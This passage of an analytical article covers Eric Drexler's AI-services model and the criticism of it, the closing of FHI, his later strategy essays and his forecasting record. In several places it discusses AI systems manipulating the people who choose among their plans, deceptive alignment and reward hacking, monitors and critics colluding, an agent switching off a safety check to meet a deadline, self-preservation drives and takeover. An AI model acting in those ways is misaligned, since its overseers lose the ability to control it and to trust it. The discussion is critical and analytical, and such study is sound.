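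Drexler's argument discusses agents last, as one product among others. He agrees that people will want plenty of them, starting with self-driving cars, but doubts that people need an agent with unlimited goals, because services could provide everything it offers. His favourite example of such a service is translation. A superb translation system would know history, chemistry and human motives, but it would only ever turn one string of characters into another. Making it better at translation makes it less likely to do anything else. Drexler writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", since any computation on other matters is waste.

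Drexler described the model in his slides as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. This makes it harder to test, because if developers build powerful open-ended agents, he can still argue that they should have followed his advice, even though his description was wrong.

Richard Ngo (2019) pointed out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that Drexler's AI work closely parallels his nanotechnology. Drexler had replaced the self-copying assembler with a factory whose machines each do a fixed job, and he now replaced the self-improving mind in much the same way.

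### How services would design a school

Drexler works out the structure for engineering design in general. Suppose a town wants a new school. One service talks to the council, looks at its sketches and asks what it has left out. A second turns the answers into a specification with floor areas, a cost limit and the fire code. A third generates thousands of candidate plans, and others simulate each one to check that it will stand up, stay warm and fit the budget. Another service, trained on what people have written about buildings and much else, predicts what parents, neighbours and wheelchair users would object to. The council then chooses from a handful of good plans that make different trade-offs, such as a cheaper building against a larger playground. Once the school is open, developers use its heating bills and complaints about it to improve the next version of the services.

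Each service has a limited job, and none of them has the job of getting the school built. But the service that presents the plans could still manipulate the council, and Drexler has a precise answer to that. Let a plan have value V if the council builds it and zero if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that the council accepts. A system that developers reward for results will maximise

expected result = p × V

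If plan A is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while plan B is worth 7 and has a 90% chance, their expected values are 5 and 6.3, so the system recommends B. It could score higher still by understating A's cost, so that the council is almost certain to accept it. Drexler would reward the system only for V, the value of the outcome if the council accepts the plan. The probability of acceptance, p, then no longer affects the reward, so the system ranks A first and gains nothing by misleading anyone.

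The algebra is right, but someone has to measure V. It takes years to find out how good a school is, and developers in a hurry may use the client's satisfaction instead, which makes persuasion a problem again. Drexler himself warns that when developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may beat the most useful.

### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against this kind of scheme in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that a system that acts for itself will beat a tool that only advises in business, because the tool has to wait for a person. Agents will also be better at thinking, Branwen added, because they can choose what to study, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult.

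Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, described a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks also don't divide cleanly. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a similar point from the history of deep learning, where systems trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that people had divided into parts. He expected services to arrive first and a single general agent to outperform them once someone could build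 it.

Drexler replies that a single agent would not avoid any of the work. Any system that designs the school must interpret requests, generate plans and test them, and combining these functions hides them without making them simpler. If they stay separate, developers can test each one and use some to check others. He thinks the pressure to remove people depends on how quickly decisions must be made. Missile defence and high-frequency trading move too fast for human decisions, but strategy usually leaves time for them. A system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer leaders excellent options, so they have little reason to give up their power.

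Ngo answers that a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice is only an expense, so a company might let the AI run the business and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

The critics were closer to the truth about how developers would build AI. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report, and its successors learned law, programming and conversation in one network. Four years later, Drexler conceded that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted well. He has a point, since a company can still divide labour among thousands of copies of one network, each with its own instructions and a limited job. But this weakens his safety argument. He wanted systems with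 different training and knowledge to check one another, and copies of one network are likely to share the same blind spots.

### Goals nobody intended

Even if services stay limited, goal-seeking could reappear in the system that coordinates them. Ngo imagines an overseer that assigns work to all the other services. It would need to know a lot about the world and follow plans for months or years, so it would have most of what makes an agent dangerous. Ngo writes that Drexler would presumably divide the overseer into services too, which again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

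Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on AI safety, raised a related problem in the discussion under Shah's summary. If a planning service were asked for a way to cure cancer, it might produce a plan that kills everyone or deceives the people who would object, even if it had strict limits on its time and resources. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai worried that somebody in a hurry would connect the planner directly to machines that carry out its plans. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would then belong to the plan and not to the service. He felt that this was easier to deal with, though he admitted that he couldn't really say why.

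Drexler had already discussed the cancer example in the report. He thinks nobody would hand "cure cancer" to one system, because medical research consists of many tasks, from developing laboratory techniques to allocating money, and the law already requires human approval for experiments on patients. This is a fair account of how hospitals and universities work, but it doesn't cover Dai's example of a person in a hurry. Drexler comes close to acknowledging this in the report when he writes that unsafe development is best seen as a bad-actor risk, that groups of services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that people who build open-ended money-maximisers would present "particularly difficult problems".

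Drexler argued that the world would have superintelligent services before it had superintelligent agents and could use the services to build defences. Dai objected that as soon as the services exist, someone can combine them into an agent or ask them to design one, so the period for preparation might be very short. The main argument in Drexler's report for a delay between the two is that services grow out of ordinary research, while self-improving agents need a conceptual breakthrough. Shah agreed with Dai that the delay was a crucial point, and he thought the case for it was not strong enough to convince everyone. Drexler later wrote, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, that he had never meant to dismiss worries about agents. He took the importance of these worries for granted, and expected that dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily and perhaps unavoidably.

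Drexler worried more about how people would use AI than about AI systems acting on their own. In the 2018 talk, he said he was scared by the rapid growth of general-purpose capabilities that bad actors could also use. He saw instability as the greatest threat over the next 10 to 20 years, with AI-written propaganda, attacks on computer networks, and an arms race that might end in nuclear war. He thought an AI system was unlikely to try to take over the world by itself, because it would have to overthrow the government of China at the first attempt, and an intelligent system would see that this was a bad idea. The argument is weaker for a system, or a government using one, that is well ahead of everybody else. When someone asked whether a state could use AI services to take over the world, Drexler answered "Maybe so" and called it very risky.

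### Automated research by 2026

Drexler named the automation of AI research as a leading indicator of faster progress. The automation he could point to in 2019 was narrow, with programs designing neural networks by searching among options that people had defined. He expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time, but thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up research by letting developers build and test people's ideas much faster.

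How much automation speeds up AI research depends on where the delays are. A laboratory can automate many short tasks and still have to wait for a long training run or for someone to decide what to try next.

AI laboratories now use AI to help build AI, as Drexler described when many people still expected that fast progress would have to wait for a machine that could improve itself. His division of AI into specialised tools has held up less well, because the systems used in this loop are general-purpose agents that help build the next model in the same line. Each released model may be fixed, as he said it would be. But when a family of models does a large share of the work on its own successors, there is little difference between a technology that improves itself and a system that improves itself. The remaining difference is that people still decide which tasks to hand over and whether to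 release the result.

### A language for machines

Drexler's other long report for FHI, *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines*, is technical report 2021-3 in the institute's *Archived Papers*. QNR stands for quasilinguistic neural representation. A neural network represents a meaning as a long list of numbers, and similar meanings get similar lists. Drexler proposed attaching these lists to words and phrases and linking them in a network, much as grammar links the words of a sentence. The English word "bank" can mean the side of a river or a lender, but the list attached to it would distinguish the two. Machines could store knowledge in this form in shared libraries for other machines to look up and build on.

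The proposal was partly a response to critics of CAIS, since separate services need some way to share what they know. The blog review *QNR Prospects* (2022) compares the idea to programming's shift from code that jumps about to code built from reusable subroutines. The reviewer, who admitted he was at the limits of his understanding, expected many small pieces of knowledge to be easier for people to inspect than one enormous network. He also noted that the same libraries would help any dangerous agent learn faster. Developers have mostly taken a different approach since then. Today's language models store most of their knowledge inside the network and exchange ordinary text, which people can read.

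### The closing of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its parent faculty, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He described it as an epitaph and did not claim it was unbiased. The Oxford Times quoted his description of the final years as "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy".

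The university gave no reason. It called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers and said that others at Oxford were likely to continue the work. When the journalist Tom Ough sent detailed questions for his history of the institute, he got the same statement back.

Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found fault on both sides. FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it and had many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Getting one small grant paid into FHI's account took 308 emails, by its staff's count. But a former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, resigned in 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that criticized him for putting his own research ahead of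 relations with the university. Neither account suggests that the university objected to FHI's conclusions about AI or any other subject.

The institute had published Drexler's reports on AI since 2015. By the time it closed, he had begun to publish elsewhere, and his essay on AI and protein design had come out the month before.

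## Writing on AI strategy since 2024

After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, Drexler stayed in Oxford and moved closer to policy work. In *About the Author* (current in May 2026), he describes himself as a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, the European arm of the policy research organisation RAND, where he studies the geopolitical effects of advanced AI. He also advises the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. GovAI listed him as an affiliate in June 2026. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, listed him as a research affiliate in January 2026.

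Drexler publishes mainly in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In June 2024 he asked what would happen if flawless software became easy to make, and by May 2025 he was writing about arms races. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* then combined 27 articles into a single argument. The essay is undated, but it mentions Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, and it was online by 15 January 2026.

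### Intelligence as a resource

Drexler starts from the claim that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". He points to how companies now copy a model onto many machines, combine it with other models and give the copies thousands of different jobs. People who worry about superintelligence, by contrast, often ask what "the AI" will want, as if there would be only one. Drexler concludes that the crucial question is how people should use AI, rather than what it will do to them.

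Much of this carries over from his 2019 model of AI services. The newer part is his account of the "implementation capacity" that the resource provides, meaning the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. If a country wanted to protect its coast from flooding, AI systems could propose thousands of barriers and test them in simulation, run the factories that make the gates, explain the controls to the operators, and use readings from the first winter to improve the next barrier. Each stage speeds up the one after it, and some of the capacity can be used to build more. Drexler calls a world with enough of this capacity "hypercapable".

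Drexler expects AI to get around many of the obstacles that usually hold up big projects, such as a shortage of skilled people or an organisation that won't change. Developers can split a job that AI can't do into parts that it can, replace a whole process where speeding up one step would achieve little, or bypass the old organisation. This argument is persuasive for software but less so for a sea wall, which needs land, concrete and the consent of local residents.

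Software is also his best example. An AI system can write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a simple checker then accepts or rejects the proof. Drexler expects "rock-solid systems" to result. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, so a verified payroll program will still pay the wrong people if it is given the wrong list.

### Where drives come from

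Drexler thinks people expect a superintelligent system to fight for its survival because every intelligence they know came from evolution. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. A model can reason about self-preservation, or even act on it in some contexts, without being organised around it. Drexler accepts that a system with a persistent, unlimited goal would have reasons to gather resources and evade constraints, but he denies that a system needs such a goal to be highly capable.

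Drexler could be right about that and still be wrong about the systems companies build. Even if training doesn't reward survival, a model can learn that it can't finish a long task if someone switches it off. Drexler does list several real risks, including reward hacking (scoring well without doing the job) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing other aims). He reasonably classes them as engineering and governance problems, but developers haven't solved them.

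### Safety from structure

Drexler's safety proposal extends the division of labour in his 2019 report. AI systems compete to produce plans, people choose one with AI advice, and specialised systems each carry out part of it with a limited task, budget and authority. Other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler now compares this to the organisation of large human projects, and points out that spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands every part of the mission.

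He argues that this structure can be trustworthy even if some of its parts are unreliable. Developers could then use very powerful systems for safety work without first proving each one safe. He thinks the systems are unlikely to collude, because planners, critics and monitors have opposing jobs, and because developers can train them differently and restrict communication between them.

The weak point may be the step where people choose a plan. People have to rely on the AI critics if the planners are far more capable than they are. Competition among critics helps only if people can tell a valid objection from one that merely sounds convincing.

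Drexler also writes that bounded tasks don't give a system reasons to seek power or survival. But an agent that seeks neither can still do harm. For example, one that has to finish a program by Friday might switch off a safety check to meet the deadline. Drexler's structure guards against this by limiting each system's authority and resources, since a task isn't really bounded if the agent doing it has access to everything. Safety then depends on people setting and enforcing the right limits every time.

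### The arithmetic of a race

Drexler argues that if steerable AI can multiply what a country can produce, governments should reconsider competing for it. When resources are fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss, but if the total could grow a thousandfold, both sides have far more to gain from the growth than from a larger share.

He bases this on logarithmic utility, the assumption that each doubling of resources is worth the same however much one already has. The value of a change is then

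ln (resources afterwards / resources now)

Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources and the total grows 1,000-fold. A power that keeps its half gains ln 1,000, or 6.9. If it takes 90% instead, it gains ln 1,800, or 7.5, so the larger share adds only 0.59. Now let it choose between a certain half through cooperation and a race for 90% that fails with probability q. If failure means staying at today's level, a gain of zero, racing pays only when

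(1 − q) × 7.5 > 6.9

That requires q to be below about 8%. The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Racing pays if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Failure leaves the racer with a thousandth of what it has today | 4% |
| The loser still gets 10% of the enlarged total | 27% |
| Cooperation has a 30% chance of failing and leaving everyone at today's level | 35% |
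| Each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last | 44% |

The case where the loser keeps 10% is the most difficult for Drexler's argument. The threshold would be 27% even if the total did not grow, because on a logarithmic scale going from 50% to 90% is worth 0.59 whatever the size of the total. Abundance therefore discourages a race only if the race puts that abundance at risk, for example through a war or the loss of control over AI. Drexler counts that risk, but his argument depends on it more than his discussion of a larger total suggests.

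He adds that no government can be confident of winning. It can't know how fast algorithms will improve, what a rival has developed or acquired in secret, how good its own intelligence reports are, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. He expects these uncertainties to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, few governments could honestly put their chance of failure below 8%. But the same secrecy would also make it hard to tell whether a rival was violating an agreement, and governments that doubt an agreement will hold have more reason to race.

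### Security without trust

Drexler concedes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". A rival with a thousand times today's resources can build far more weapons, which a country may fear however rich it becomes. He proposes better verification and stronger defence as remedies.

Drexler relies on structured transparency for verification, which means revealing agreed information to a rival or inspector while keeping the rest secret. For example, two states that have agreed not to build a certain weapon could each let an AI system search their factory records for signs of it. The system would remove trade secrets from what it passes on, answer only approved kinds of questions, and limit how many it answers and when. A wider search would need permission from both governments. Drexler lists all of these controls and adds that people must govern what the system flags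 and reports.

Such a scheme could make inspection acceptable to states that would never let foreign officials read their files. But it works only on the records and sites that a state opens to it, and Drexler lists secretly developed capabilities among the reasons nobody can be sure of winning a race.

His other remedy is to use the new capacity to deploy "verifiably defensive systems" so quickly and in such numbers that attack becomes pointless. He acknowledges that deterrence has kept nuclear rivals stable and that verification may not be strictly necessary, but he considers deterrence fragile. However, factories that could build defences quickly could probably build weapons too, and defences can also protect a country that plans to strike first. Drexler does not say in the *Framework* essay which systems would avoid these problems.

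He doesn't expect governments to adopt any of this soon. He argues that analysts can work out the options while official rivalry continues, and that leaders can turn to those options when a crisis breaks the old consensus. He even sees a use for military strength, provided that a government uses it to warn and not to threaten. He takes this distinction from the strategist Thomas Schelling, for whom a warning describes what will happen anyway, while a threat promises punishment. A rival watching a military build-up may find it hard to tell whether it is a warning or a threat.

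### What he leaves out

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an admirer of Drexler and his former colleague at FHI, wrote *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* after more than a decade of reading him. He values Drexler for pushing readers to consider AI systems that could be built, and stresses that Drexler is neither predicting what developers will build nor quite prescribing what they should. But the guide also lists important questions on which Drexler has little to say, including when people will want agents even if they could do without them, what happens if only a few companies can afford the largest models, how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong, and which effects of AI will come first.

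The first two are serious gaps. Drexler's safety structure is optional, so it doesn't protect anyone from a company that finds a free-running agent cheaper. The arithmetic of shared abundance treats each country as a single party, but nearly all of a country's half of a thousandfold increase could go to the owners of a few firms.

Cotton-Barratt notes that Drexler sometimes touches on several of these questions. A participant in the 2019 debate over AI services complained on LessWrong that Drexler ignores them even when others raise them. Cotton-Barratt replied that Drexler might not think he is the best person to answer them and might find them a distraction from his main points, but made clear that this was a guess.

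Readers also complain about the prose. Cotton-Barratt calls it abstract and dense, and advises reading a whole article for the general picture before returning to individual paragraphs. LessWrong commenters were much harsher about the *Framework* essay. One suspected that AI had written much of it. Drexler had acknowledged this at the end of the essay, saying that Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, while he steered the drafts and edited the result. Another commenter said the essay was mostly vague metaphors that explained no mechanisms.

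The general complaint is fair, because the essay states many conclusions and leaves the reasons to the articles it summarises. Drexler complains in the essay that complex ideas become false as they spread and lose their qualifications, and summaries carry the same risk. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the essay was a poor place to start and changed the guide's recommendation. Some of the detailed complaints are mistaken, though. One commenter rejected the claim that optimisation means using fewer resources, since a salesman wants to sell as much as possible, but Drexler was writing about assignments with a deadline and a budget, where the claim makes sense.

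### The forecasting record

When Drexler and his co-authors addressed the question of when molecular nanotechnology would arrive in a 1991 book, they answered, "No one knows" (quoted in Ventura 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*). Within a few years, Drexler was giving dates for its arrival.

The earliest prediction is in a 1993 *Wired* article, which Elon University preserves in its database of predictions. Drexler wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He predicted that devices would shrink to molecular dimensions and that a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. The prediction was far off. The fastest computer of June 1993 performed about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would have performed 60 quadrillion a second. In 2015 the fastest computer, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 34 quadrillion a second and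 filled a large hall.

According to a later account by the Foresight Institute, Drexler advised in 1994 that people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology should conservatively allow 20 years, and that people worried about a competitor getting it first should allow 10. These were cautious assumptions for two different purposes, so the 10-year figure was not a forecast. The 20-year figure is harder to defend, because a conservative date for the benefits should be a late one, and no molecular factories had been built by the end of 2014.

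Drexler's most damaging forecasts date from 1995. According to a commenter on the EA Forum, a later review of seven futurists' predictions ranked him last. The commenter says Drexler had expected complete assemblers by 2026, along with the revival of people frozen after death, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. These forecasts probably come from "Future Forecasts" in issue 15 of a transhumanist magazine. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's contents, credits the piece to Drexler and six others. *A double feature on the Extropians* announces a review of seven such forecasts from 1995 and calls them best estimates, so they were not certainties. The item about the solar system may also be garbled, because even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and a space engineer is unlikely to have expected an economy there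 within about 30 years.

Still, Drexler came last among the people who answered the same questions, and that comparison is better evidence than a list of his misses. His defenders on the forum cited one successful prediction, in *Engines of Creation*, that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade. The World Wide Web opened to the public five years after the book was published. Cotton-Barratt argued that if all of the 1995 forecasts came true in the next 30 years, Drexler would in some sense have been wrong only by a factor of two, which would be mostly a win. The critic was confident that no more than one of them would come true.

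The critic was less bothered by the dates than by the influence of a writer whose persuasive picture of the future had, in the critic's view, turned out badly wrong. That criticism goes too far if applied to the technical work, because *Nanosystems* is about what physics allows and sets no deadline. The missed dates do count against Drexler's judgement of how quickly a possible technology becomes real. That judgement matters in the strategy essays, where he tells readers, "It's later than you think."

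Drexler answers that he is not trying to predict. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options", he writes. His method is to assume a good outcome and work backwards to what it would require. This is a sensible way to find options that others have missed, but a government needs odds to choose between them. It can't use the argument against racing without some idea of whether its chance of failure is 5% or 50%. Drexler also predicts in the same essay that AI will break many apparent bottlenecks and that its costs will fall or its performance rise.
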